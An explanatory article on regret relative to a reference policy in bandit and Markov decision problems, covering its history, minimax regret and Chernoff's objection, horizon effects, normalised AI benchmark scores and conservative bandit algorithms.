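# Finite-horizon regret relative to a reference policy

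## What regret relative to a reference policy measures

Regret relative to a reference policy measures how well a policy, or way of making decisions, performs over a fixed number of steps. It is the expected total reward of a named reference policy minus the expected total reward of the policy being evaluated. Statisticians, game theorists and machine-learning researchers use it for problems in which decisions come one after another and each can teach something useful for the next, such as which treatment to give the next patient, which advertisement to show the next visitor, or how much stock to order this week. Textbooks usually take the best possible policy as the reference, but the definition works with any other policy too, which matters when the best one is unknown, takes too much computation to find, or does not exist.

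### Bandits, Markov decision processes and policies

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, called arms, and at each step pulls one and sees what it pays. Each arm pays at random from its own fixed distribution, which the gambler does not know, and pulls do not affect later payouts. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) traces the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush moved from studying mice in a T-shaped maze to studying people at a machine with two levers. William Thompson had already raised the problem in 1933 because he thought it cruel to run a medical trial blindly while evidence was building up that one drug worked better. In both gambling and medical trials, learning about a doubtful option uses steps that could have gone to the option that currently looks best.

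In a Markov decision process, actions also affect what happens later. The environment is always in one of several states, and each action brings a reward and leads to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a warehouse, the state might be the current stock and the action tonight's order, which changes what can be sold tomorrow. A bandit is a Markov decision process with only one state. Reinforcement learning is the study of methods for acting well in these processes, usually without knowing the probabilities beforehand.

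A policy is a rule that gives the next action from the observations so far. "Always pull arm 2" is a policy. So is "pull each arm once, then keep pulling whichever has the higher average", which most people would call a learning algorithm; the definition covers both. The environment is whatever produces observations and rewards in response to actions, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps over which the rewards add up. Some problems restart from time to time, as when one game ends and another begins, and each run between restarts is an episode. With K episodes of H steps each, T = KH. (The literature is untidy on this: Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses "horizon length" for H and keeps T for the total.)

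### Value and signed regret

The value of a policy π in an environment E is its expected total reward over the horizon,

V_T(π, E) = 𝔼[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t and the expectation 𝔼 averages over all the chance involved, including any randomisation in the policy. The regret of π relative to a reference policy ρ is then

Reg_T(π; ρ, E) = V_T(ρ, E) − V_T(π, E).

Positive regret means that π did worse than the reference, and negative regret means that it did better. If a problem uses costs instead of rewards, regret is the policy's expected cost minus the reference's, so that positive still means worse.

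This comparison runs each policy separately from the start, so each policy's value depends on the results of its own actions. If the reference orders more stock than π, its value reflects the larger inventory it would have had and the cost of storing it.

For a given environment and horizon, the reference's value is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change how policies rank by value. Lattimore and Szepesvári give two reasons to use regret anyway. Regret stays the same if a constant is added to every reward, so it supplies a natural zero. It can also be read as the value lost by not knowing the environment, though they warn that this reading holds only if the comparison includes the optimal policy.

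In a bandit, regret has a simple form. Write μ_i for the mean reward of arm i and N_i for the number of times π pulls it, and let the reference be "always pull arm j". Whenever π pulls arm i it earns μ_i on average, so its value is the sum over arms of μ_i 𝔼[N_i]. The reference earns Tμ_j. Since the pulls add up to T, that is also the sum over arms of μ_j 𝔼[N_i]. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

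Reg_T = Σ_i (μ_j − μ_i) 𝔼[N_i].

The regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap to the reference arm times its expected number of pulls. If the reference is the best arm, no gap is negative, so the regret is not negative either.

Suppose a policy chooses between two arms with means 0.5 and 0.6, and over 100 steps it pulls the weaker arm 30 times and the better arm 70 times. Its value is 30 × 0.5 + 70 × 0.6 = 57. Always pulling the better arm has value 60, so the policy's regret relative to that reference is 3, which equals 30 pulls of the weaker arm times the gap of 0.1. Always pulling the weaker arm has value 50, so the same policy has regret −7 relative to that reference, meaning it gains 7 over it.

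### Realised regret, expected regret and pseudo-regret

Everything above concerns averages, but the result of a single run also depends on luck, and three different quantities have similar names. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define the realised regret of a run as the highest total reward any single arm would have given in that run, minus the total the player collected. Expected regret is the average of realised regret over runs. Pseudo-regret takes averages before choosing the best arm, so it is the highest expected total of any single arm minus the player's expected total.

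The order of the two operations matters. Suppose both arms are fair coins that pay 1 for heads, and T is 100. Every policy has zero pseudo-regret, since neither coin is better. Expected regret is about 2.8, because after 100 tosses one coin is usually ahead by luck, and the benchmark uses that coin's total. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret for random rewards, partly because such fluctuations generally prevent any bound on expected regret from being better than order √T, while good policies can keep pseudo-regret to order log T.

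The term pseudo-regret also has more than one meaning. Lattimore and Szepesvári use it for a random quantity, the sum of the gaps of the arms actually pulled in one run. This excludes the noise in the rewards but keeps the variation in the choices, so they think it is arguably a better measure of a policy's skill. When the reference is one named policy, expected regret equals pseudo-regret defined as an expectation, because there is no best arm to pick before or after averaging.

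Average regret can hide large differences between runs. Lattimore and Szepesvári set an exercise on the same two arms, with means 0.5 and 0.6 and 100 steps. The reader simulates 1,000 runs of Follow-the-Leader, which tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives a reward of 0 on its first pull and the weaker arm gives 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the weaker arm's stays above 0, so the rule never pulls the better arm again. In those runs it pulls the weaker arm 99 times and the gaps add up to 9.9, close to the maximum of 10.

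### Growth with the horizon, and where the idea came from

That failure gets worse as the horizon grows. In one run in five, Follow-the-Leader loses 0.1 at nearly every step, so its expected regret relative to the better arm is at least 0.02(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. A policy has sublinear regret when its total regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per step tends to zero or below. If the reference is the best arm, such a policy earns as much per step in the long run as someone who knew the best arm from the start.

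Scoring a decision by its shortfall predates these sequential problems. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule for a single decision that chooses the action whose largest shortfall, over all the ways the world might be, is smallest. Robbins (1952) applied the same kind of comparison to a sequence of decisions in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a payment of $1 for each head. Without using the word regret, he measured a rule by its average loss per toss "due to ignorance" of which coin was better.

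Robbins first examined a rule that keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. In the long run it loses at most 17.2 cents per toss, whatever the coins. For coins with chances of heads 0.5 and 0.6, his formula gives a loss of about 4.4 cents, hardly better than the 5 cents lost by picking a coin at random and sticking to it. Both rules have linear regret. He then described a rule with sublinear regret. It reserves one set of steps for coin A and another for coin B, regardless of results, and both sets grow sparser over time. At all remaining steps it tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The forced tosses never stop, so early bad luck cannot permanently rule out the better coin, but they take up a vanishing share of the steps. The average loss tends to zero for every pair of coins.

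James Hannan, another statistician, introduced an opponent in 1957. His player repeats the same game, knows the payoffs and sees the opponent's moves. The player's results are compared with those of the single action that would have done best against the moves the opponent made. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the start of the theory of repeated play to Hannan's paper and the work of David Blackwell. They note that for a long time nobody recognised the version in which players see only their own payoffs as a bandit problem.

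The word "regret" appears, in quotation marks, in Lai and Robbins (1985), *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, together with the formula that sums each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. They also proved a lower bound on regret relative to the best arm. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the arms, then in the long run its regret must be at least c log T. The constant c is the sum, over the inferior arms, of each arm's gap divided by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best arm, which measures how easily data from that arm distinguish it from the best one.

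For arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, c is about 4.9. At T = 100, c ln T is 22.6, which cannot be a lower bound on regret because pulling the weaker arm at all 100 steps gives a regret of only 10. The formula exceeds the largest possible regret until T is about 275. The theorem describes the limit as T grows, so it does not forecast the regret from treating 100 patients.

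Other bounds cover the worst case at a given horizon. For bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, Lattimore and Szepesvári report that every policy has worst-case regret of at least order √T and that some policies achieve this order. For episodic Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, Murphy gives the lowest achievable worst-case regret as order √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

### When there is an optimal policy to compare with

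If the environment is known and finite and the horizon is finite, an optimal policy always exists. With finitely many actions, observations and steps there are finitely many policies that do not randomise, so one of them has the highest value, and randomising among them cannot raise the maximum. Nobody has to try them all. Backward induction starts from the end. Let W_k(s) be the most that any policy can expect to earn from state s with k steps left, so that W₀(s) = 0. Then

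W_k(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) W_{k−1}(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′. Working up from k = 1 to k = T and noting the maximising action each time yields the optimal policy. Its choice can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose a farmer can harvest for 1 and stay put, or plant for 0 and earn 3 at every later step. With one step left harvesting is better, and with two steps left planting is, by 3 to 2.

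An optimal policy can be missing for several reasons, most commonly because the environment is unknown. Suppose two arms have means 0.5 and 0.6, but the gambler cannot tell which is which. In either case, always pulling the better arm is optimal, and Lattimore and Szepesvári observe that only a policy that does so has zero regret. The gambler must make the first pull without any evidence, so no single policy is best in both cases. Savage's response is to minimise the worst regret over the candidate environments. Another response, which Murphy describes as the Bayesian approach, is to assign a probability to each candidate and maximise the average value. This gives an optimal policy, but it depends on the probabilities chosen.

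That policy may still be impossible to compute, even if it exists. For arms that pay 0 or 1 with independent uniform priors, backward induction runs over the possible records of wins and losses on each arm. With two arms and 100 steps there are about 4.6 million such records, which a computer handles easily, but with ten arms there are about 3 × 10²². Murphy calls the calculation intractable for this reason. He notes that the Gittins index makes the problem tractable when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted, but that it does not extend to bandits in which the best arm varies with side information.

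Rewards may also be set by an opponent instead of drawn from a fixed distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets what each machine pays at each step. If the gambler does not randomise, an owner with two machines can predict every pull, setting the machine the gambler will choose to pay 0 and the other to pay 1. The gambler earns nothing, while one of the machines pays at least T/2 in total. The same holds for every policy without randomisation, so none is best against all owners. Analysts therefore usually compare the gambler with the best single action in hindsight.

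Finally, with an infinite horizon there may be a best value that no policy attains, even when everything is known. Suppose a player may stop once, and stopping at step k pays 1 − 1/k. Stopping one step later always pays slightly more, but never stopping pays nothing, so the player can get as close to 1 as she likes but cannot reach it. If the game instead ends at T = 100, a best policy exists, which is to stop at step 100 and collect 0.99.

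### What can serve as the reference

The simplest reference is a single fixed policy, such as a default action or the procedure a firm already follows. The policy does not have to be optimal, but someone must be able to compute or estimate its value.

A comparator class is a set Π of policies whose best member serves as the reference. The comparison picks that member with knowledge of the environment, which the learner lacks:

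Reg_T(π; Π, E) = max over ρ in Π of V_T(ρ, E) − V_T(π, E).

If the class contains one constant policy per arm, regret relative to it is the pseudo-regret of an ordinary bandit. A larger class is harder to compete with, and Lattimore and Szepesvári caution that the class should keep the regret guarantee meaningful but still achievable by some policy. Regret relative to a class can be negative, because π need not belong to it. For example, if one arm gives reward only in the first half of the steps and the other only in the second half, a policy that switches at the right moment collects more reward than any constant policy, so its regret relative to the constant policies is negative.

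More generally, a reference can be a rule ρ(E) that assigns a policy to each environment. The rule may assign the optimal policy for E or a less demanding one, such as the policy a particular heuristic would produce from E's true probabilities. If the environment changes during the run, the rule may assign a new policy after each change. Murphy uses the term "dynamic regret" for regret relative to the policies that are optimal at each moment.

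The reference can even be a number b, such as a sales target or an upper bound on what any policy could earn. The regret is then b − V_T(π, E). Because b does not come from a policy, adding a constant c to every reward changes the regret unless b also rises by cT, and b may be more than any policy can earn. With arms whose means are 0.5 and 0.6, a gambler who always pulls the better arm still has a regret of 5 against a target of 65 over 100 steps. If the target stays at 0.65 per step, that gambler's regret grows in proportion to T.

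## When the choice of reference or horizon changes the ranking

Within one environment and horizon the reference's value is a constant, so it cancels when one policy's regret is subtracted from another's:

Reg_T(π₁; ρ, E) − Reg_T(π₂; ρ, E) = V_T(π₂, E) − V_T(π₁, E).

The reference also drops out of an average over several environments, as long as the weights are fixed. If environment E has weight p(E), the average regret of π is

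Σ_E p(E) V_T(ρ(E), E) − Σ_E p(E) V_T(π, E),

and the first sum is the same for every π. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the version for costs: minimising expected regret is the same as minimising expected cost. Someone who is willing to put probabilities on the environments can therefore ignore the reference when choosing a policy.

Both results require the two policies to have the same reference value in each environment. They can fail if that value depends on events the policy caused, such as the moves of an opponent who reacts to the policy.

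### Two environments and three references

Suppose a farm can follow policy A, which earns 60 in a dry year and 40 in a wet one, or policy B, which earns 50 and 46. If dry and wet years are equally likely, A earns 50 on average and B earns 48, so A's average regret is lower by 2 against any reference.

Now suppose the farm has no probabilities and compares worst cases. Against a reference that earns 70 in a dry year and 46 in a wet one, A's regrets are 10 and 6 and B's are 20 and 0, so A has the smaller worst-case regret. Against a reference that earns 50 and 70, A's regrets are −10 and 30 and B's are 0 and 24, so B ranks higher. Taking the maximum causes the reversal, because the reference affects which year is each policy's worst. With these numbers, A ranks higher if the reference earns over 10 more in a dry year than in a wet one, and B does if the difference is under 10. Adding the same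 amount to the reference in both years doesn't change the ranking.

Ratios can reverse the order even with fixed probabilities. Against a reference that earns 100 and 20, A's ratios are 0.6 and 2.0, which average 1.3, while B's are 0.5 and 2.3, which average 1.4. Division makes a unit earned in a wet year count five times as much as a unit earned in a dry year, so B's lead of 6 in wet years outweighs A's lead of 10 in dry ones. (The worst-case version of such a ratio is the competitive ratio, common in problems where the reference knows the future.)

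| Reference (dry, wet) | Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 46 | Average regret | 8 | 10 | A |
| 50, 70 | Average regret | 10 | 12 | A |
| 70, 46 | Worst-case regret | 10 | 20 | A |
| 50, 70 | Worst-case regret | 30 | 24 | B |
| 100, 20 | Average ratio | 1.3 | 1.4 | B |

### Minimax regret

Savage's minimax regret takes the best available option in each environment as the reference. If the farm has only A and B, the best it can do is 60 in a dry year and 46 in a wet one. A's worst regret is 6 and B's is 10, so A ranks first under this rule.

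The older alternative is maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst-case value. It gives the same ranking as worst-case regret against a reference that earns the same amount in every environment. Here it chooses B, because B's worst year brings 46 and A's brings 40. Anderson and Zachary explain why planners often prefer regret. An electricity planner might consider a future in which homes switch to hydrogen heating, and the hydrogen network is very expensive whatever power stations are built. Minimising the worst cost would then mean planning for that future alone, even if the choice of power stations hardly matters there. Regret removes the shared expense by subtracting the best achievable cost in each future. They also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343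 when minimising the worst cost and 0.329 with minimax regret.

Because the two rules use different references, they can also disagree on the same real data. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) returns to records of young male offenders in Utah. Judges had confined 11 percent of them, of whom 23 percent committed no new offence within two years. Of the 89 percent who were not confined, 41 percent committed none. Without assumptions about how each group would have fared under the other sentence, the share who commit no new offence could be anywhere from 2.5 to 91.5 percent if judges confined everyone, and from 36.5 to 47.5 percent if they confined no one. Maximin therefore favours confining no one. But the maximum regret of that policy is 55 percentage points (91.5 minus 36.5), against 45 for confining everyone, so minimax regret favours confinement.

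### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. He considered this objection very serious. Suppose the farm could also plant rice, which earns nothing in a dry year and 70 in a wet one. The best achievable values are now 60 in a dry year and 70 in a wet one. A's worst regret rises from 6 to 30, B's rises from 10 to 24, and rice has a worst regret of 60. The choice under minimax regret therefore switches from A to B, although both earn what they did before and the farm would not plant rice.

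This violates the principle that decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Comparisons between pairs can also form a cycle. Given only two options, minimax regret picks the one whose largest advantage over the other in any single environment is greater. Let x earn 3, 2 and 0 in three environments, y earn 0, 3 and 2, and z earn 2, 0 and 3. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, because in each pair the winner's largest advantage is 3 and the loser's is 2.

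Some theorists don't think these violations matter much. Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that obeying such an axiom is not a sound test of a decision rule by itself, because the context of the decision matters. Manski replies that a violation should count only if it makes people worse off. He points out that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option does at least as well in every environment and better in some. On this view, the farm that switches to B has not made a mistake, because B is better in wet years.

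That reply is weaker when the people who propose the options also gain from the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can always make minimax regret choose it by adding another suitably designed option. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret each year to decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. In one of their examples, with candidate projects X, Y and Z, the rule selects only Y. If Z is withdrawn, the rule selects both X and Y, even though it had not selected Z before.

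They show that measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one blocks their construction, but measuring it from the mean does not. They also prove that with three or more options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and ignores irrelevant options must amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Planners who adopted minimax regret to avoid probabilities would therefore have to bring them back to remove the effect of irrelevant options completely.

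In sequential problems, options also disappear as time passes. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) considers whether forgone options should still count. Suppose the farm must order rice seed in January, and A and B do not differ until February. In January, minimax regret favours B. If the farm drops rice from the comparison after the deadline, minimax regret favours A in February, even though the farm has learned nothing new about the weather.

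Fixing the reference in advance avoids these problems. If the farm compares every policy with 70 in a dry year and 46 in a wet one, A's worst regret is 10 and B's is 20, whether or not rice is available. Each policy's worst regret depends only on its own values and the reference, so new options cannot reorder old ones and preferences cannot form a circle. A natural choice of reference is a policy already in use, and a planner can then look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over it. The choice still needs a justification, because fixing 50 in a dry year and 70 in a wet one would have favoured B just as consistently.

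### How the horizon changes the ranking

The horizon can reverse a ranking even in a single known environment. Suppose A earns 0.5 at every step, while B earns 0.2 for the first 20 steps and 0.6 afterwards, as a policy might if it spends its early steps learning. From step 20 onwards, B's regret relative to A is

0.5T − [20 × 0.2 + 0.6(T − 20)] = 8 − 0.1T.

B's regret minus A's is 3 at T = 50, 0 at T = 80 and −12 at T = 200, whichever reference policy is used. A hospital with 50 patients to treat should therefore prefer A, and one with 200 should prefer B. If these two horizons are equally likely, the average difference is −4.5, so B is the better choice.

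For problems with no natural end, the overtaking criterion ranks one policy above another if it is ahead at every sufficiently long horizon. B overtakes A here because its total is higher at every T above 80. The criterion can separate policies that look equal in the long run. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) applies it to reaching a target, where two strategies may be equally likely to get there eventually but one may be more likely to have arrived by any sufficiently late deadline.

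Sometimes neither policy stays ahead as the horizon grows. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) describes a choice between two reward streams. The first gives 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the second gives c once and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The first stream's lead is 2 − c at every odd horizon and −c at every even one. If c is 0.5, the first stream is ahead by 1.5 after 99 steps and behind by 0.5 after 100.

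Long-run average reward does not distinguish the two streams, since both average 1 per step however large c is. Jonsson discusses a finer test, average overtaking, which averages the lead over all horizons up to T and then lets T grow. The average lead tends to 1 − c, so the first stream is better if c is below 1. A fixed horizon avoids the difficulty, but we learn little about the policies from a result that depends on whether T is 99 or 100.

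### Running both policies on the same random events

In practice people often have to estimate these differences from simulations. Suppose each policy's total reward has a standard deviation of 10 from run to run. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference between two totals is 10² + 10² = 200. If both policies face the same random events, their totals tend to rise and fall together, and the variance is

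10² + 10² − 2 × ρ × 10 × 10,

where ρ now stands for the correlation between the totals. At a correlation of 0.9 the variance is 20. With 20 runs of each policy, the standard error of the average difference falls from about 3.2 to 1, which could be enough to detect A's lead of 2 on the farm. In a simulated bandit, one can draw every arm's reward at every step beforehand and let both policies play against the same table.

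Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing on a simulated economy of 100 households. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so two runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers. Sharma trained a government's tax policy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Correlations between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government's goal combined output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

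This evidence comes from one simulator, and the benefit of pairing depends on how the two policies' results are correlated. If events that help one policy hurt the other, the correlation is negative and pairing increases the variance.

### Normalised benchmark scores

Researchers who test AI systems on many tasks face the ratio problem in another form. Points in one video game are not comparable with points in another, so they commonly rescale each score as

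(score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference).

For Atari games, the lower reference is usually a random policy and the upper is a human player. Subtracting one system's normalised score from another's on the same game cancels the lower reference in the numerator, but the difference is still divided by the gap between the references, so that gap sets how much the game counts in the average. *ANO* (2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning method, uses references of 400 and 3,000 for AirRaid and 380 and 4,000 for Carnival. An extra 100 points therefore adds 0.038 to the normalised score in AirRaid and 0.028 in Carnival.

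The same score also means different things under different references. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that a score of 1 means human-level play if the reference is an average human, while a score above 1 means superhuman play if the reference is the best human. The developers of the Beam model replaced their upper reference as stronger models appeared, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same set of references. A very small gap between a task's references can also let that task dominate the average. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents tune machine-learning programs, limits the score on each task for this reason.

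Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, show that the method of comparing agents with a reference can affect their ranking. They studied benchmarks in which AI agents speed up existing software and are scored against a reference patch. One benchmark, GSO, counts the tasks on which an agent matches the reference. Another, SWE-fficiency, divides the agent's speedup by the reference's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives great weight to ratios near zero. Eight entries appear on both leaderboards, and 9 of their 28 pairs are ranked differently. The GPT-5 entry is seventh on one leaderboard and second on the other.

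Some of that disagreement comes from the tasks, which differ between the benchmarks. But when Chen and colleagues rescored the same SWE-fficiency results with the minimum ratio for a task raised from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight ranks changed. Under the official rule, an entry's worst ten of 498 tasks account for 58.5 to 82.8 percent of its score weight.

Changing the reference does not always have a large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that scores an AI system by the number of actions it needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score on each level as the squared ratio of the human action count to the system's count, with a cap. Doubling the human count on one level would quadruple every score there that stays below the cap, and give that level more influence on the total. The organisers originally used the second-best human as the reference, but ARC Prize's *Measuring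 Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this meant one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. They switched to a median player, which raised scores by only about half a percentage point, according to *arc agi 3 human baseline now means median not outlier*.

Chernoff's objection applies directly when the other entrants supply the reference. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which tests AI systems on past programming contests, reports that some contests rank entrants by relative scores, and it recomputes those scores from everyone's results once the AI system joins. Suppose a contest divides each score by the best score on that test case, and that A scores 60 and 40 on two cases while B scores 50 and 46. A leads 1.87 to 1.83. If a newcomer scores 100 and 0, it finishes last with a total of 1, but A's total falls to 1.47 and B's to 1.50, which puts B ahead of A.

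## Testing new options while protecting the income of a default

A firm that already has an acceptable policy can judge a learning algorithm against two references. The best available option is the target, and the current policy sets a floor, because the firm may not be able to afford earning much less than before, even briefly. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) combines the two. In its example, a fictional company called Zonlex earns a small sum for each click on its landing page. The manager suspects another page would earn more, but the company needs cash and must never fall more than 10 percent behind what the current page would have earned.

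The present page is the default arm, with mean reward μ₀, and there are K alternatives with unknown means. If the algorithm pulls arm I_s at step s, the floor requires

μ_{I₁} + μ_{I₂} + … + μ_{I_t} ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every t up to T,

with α = 0.1 for Zonlex. In other words, regret relative to the default must never exceed αμ₀t. The condition uses the arms' means, so a run of bad luck with a good page does not count as a breach. The algorithm may also fail with some small probability δ that the firm sets in advance.

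Standard bandit algorithms break this floor because they try every page early, before they have earned anything to offset the bad ones. Zonlex could instead run an ordinary A/B test on 10 percent of its traffic. Wu and colleagues object that if the two best pages perform similarly, such a test may take too long to tell them apart, and stopping early gives up the possible improvement.

### The budget

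The budget is the amount by which the algorithm is ahead of the floor:

Z_t = μ_{I₁} + … + μ_{I_t} − (1 − α) μ₀ t.

Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 at every step. Each default play adds 0.05 to the budget, and each trial of an arm with mean 0 subtracts 0.45, so one such trial uses up what nine default plays add. Trying an arm with mean 0.4 subtracts only 0.05, and trying one with mean 0.6 adds 0.15, three times as much as a default play. But the arm's mean is unknown before the trial.

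### BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB

Both algorithms that Wu and colleagues analyse build on UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB gives each arm a score equal to its average reward so far plus a margin of error, and pulls the arm with the highest score. The margin shrinks as data on the arm accumulate. An arm that does badly in its first few pulls by chance therefore keeps a wide margin, so UCB tries it again, whereas Follow-the-Leader would not.

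BudgetFirst plays the default until the budget can cover the largest regret that UCB could incur over the whole horizon, and then runs UCB without further checks. Suppose UCB's regret relative to the best arm is at most 3√t after any t steps, which is 300 for a horizon of 10,000. Each default play adds 0.05 to the budget, so the algorithm needs 6,000 of them to save 300. If the best arm has mean 0.6, those plays earn 600 less than the best arm would, and the total regret may reach 900. With a horizon of 40,000, UCB's bound doubles to 600, the saving phase to 12,000 steps, and the total to 1,800. The floor multiplies the regret bound by three at both horizons.

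Conservative UCB saves only as much as it needs for the next trial. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for every alternative. The lower bound is the average minus the margin, or zero if that is negative.
2. It selects the arm with the highest upper bound, as UCB would.
3. It works out the smallest budget it could have after pulling that arm, by crediting every past pull of an alternative, and the new one, with the arm's current lower bound.
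4. If the result is at least zero, it pulls the selected arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

In the example, the algorithm plays the default for the first nine steps. At step 10, those plays have earned 4.5 and the floor is also 4.5, so the algorithm can try an alternative even if that trial earns nothing. The algorithm recomputes the lower bounds at every step, so it gradually credits a good alternative for its early trials too.

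The additional price is additive because the need for default plays fades. UCB soon stops pulling an arm that is clearly inferior, so the damage each bad arm can do to the budget is limited. An arm above the floor adds to the budget with every pull, and this gain eventually outweighs the uncertainty about its mean. Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with T. The first term is what UCB would pay without a floor, and the second is the price of the floor.

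This comparison is a little unfair to BudgetFirst. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that its multiplicative penalty comes from saving too much, not from saving first. In the example, the best arm is 0.15 above the floor, so the shortfall below the floor after m steps of UCB is at most 3√m − 0.15m. This bound peaks at 15, when m = 100, and then declines. Saving 15 takes 300 default plays and loses 30 relative to the best arm, whatever the horizon. However, a firm has to know the gap between the default and the best arm to calculate this figure, whereas Conservative UCB doesn't require it.

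Wu and colleagues prove that if an algorithm respects the floor in every environment, then in some environment its expected regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2, with the constants rounded. For nine alternatives and 10,000 steps, these are about 3.5 and 42 when α = 0.1, so the second term, which reflects ordinary learning, is larger. When α = 0.001, the first term rises to about 350. The proof uses the floor only at the last step, so the bound also applies to a firm that cares only about its final total.

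Yang and colleagues refine the first part to order KΔ/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ)), where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the default. With αμ₀ = 0.05, this is about 13 per alternative for a gap of 0.1 and about 3 for a gap of 0.01. Caution adds little regret when the default is nearly optimal, because playing the default loses little reward.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a default with mean 0.5, one alternative with mean 0.6 and three with mean 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB was eventually nearly as good as UCB. An algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end did even better, but it fell below the floor in the early steps.

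### When the default's mean is unknown

A firm that has used its default for years may know μ₀ well. If it doesn't, μ₀ affects both what the algorithm has earned and what it should have earned. With N₀ default plays in t steps, the budget is

(earnings from alternatives) + (N₀ − (1 − α)t) μ₀.

If at least 90 percent of the steps went to the default, the bracket is not negative, and the floor holds whatever μ₀ is because no arm has a negative mean. Once the alternatives take more than 10 percent, the bracket turns negative, and the floor may be broken if the default is better than it looks. Wu and colleagues therefore use an upper confidence bound for μ₀ in this formula. The order of the regret bound stays the same, and in their simulations not knowing μ₀ made little difference.

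Computing separate bounds for the default and an alternative can still lead to rejecting a better alternative if both depend on the same unknown. Suppose the data put the default's mean between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on general demand, while the alternative earns 0.03 more at any level of demand. A test that compares the alternative's lowest value, 0.48, with 90 percent of the default's highest, 0.495, rejects the alternative even though it is certainly better. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) bounds the difference directly for rewards that are linear in known features, and reports that the algorithm falls back on the default much less often.

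### The price of favouring one arm

A percentage floor allows larger absolute losses as the horizon grows. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, regret relative to the default may reach 500 after 10,000 steps and 5,000 after 100,000. A firm might prefer to cap this regret at a fixed total B. At the last step, that is the same as setting α = B/(μ₀T), which changes the term K/(αμ₀) in the lower bound to KT/B. A smaller B therefore means larger regret relative to some other arm.

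Lattimore, one of Wu's co-authors, had already studied this trade-off in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015). The paper considers K arms in total and defines R_i as an algorithm's worst-case regret relative to arm i, over all environments in which the arms' means differ by at most 1. The Pareto regret frontier consists of the lists R₁, …, R_K in which no entry can fall without another rising. Up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a list if each R_i is either at least T or at least the sum of T/R_j over the other arms j.

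The proof of the lower bound compares pairs of environments. In the first, the favoured arm, arm 1, which has the smallest R_i, has mean 1/2, and every other arm k has mean 1/2 − ε_k, where ε_k = 4R_k/T. The second environment is the same except that one other arm k now has mean 1/2 + ε_k. Each pull of any other arm then loses at least ε_k relative to arm k. The total loss may not exceed R_k, which equals ε_kT/4, so the algorithm must pull arm k at least three quarters of the time. By the same reasoning, it must pull arm 1 at least three quarters of the time in the first environment.

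The algorithm therefore has to tell the two environments apart, and only pulls of arm k can help. Since the rewards are noisy and the means differ by 2ε_k, it needs on the order of 1/ε_k² pulls of arm k. It must make them even in the original environment, where each one loses ε_k relative to arm 1. Checking arm k thus costs on the order of 1/ε_k, or T/R_k. Summing over the other arms gives

R₁ ≥ constant × (T/R₂ + T/R₃ + … + T/R_K).

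If R₁ = B, at least one other arm must have a worst-case regret of order KT/B.

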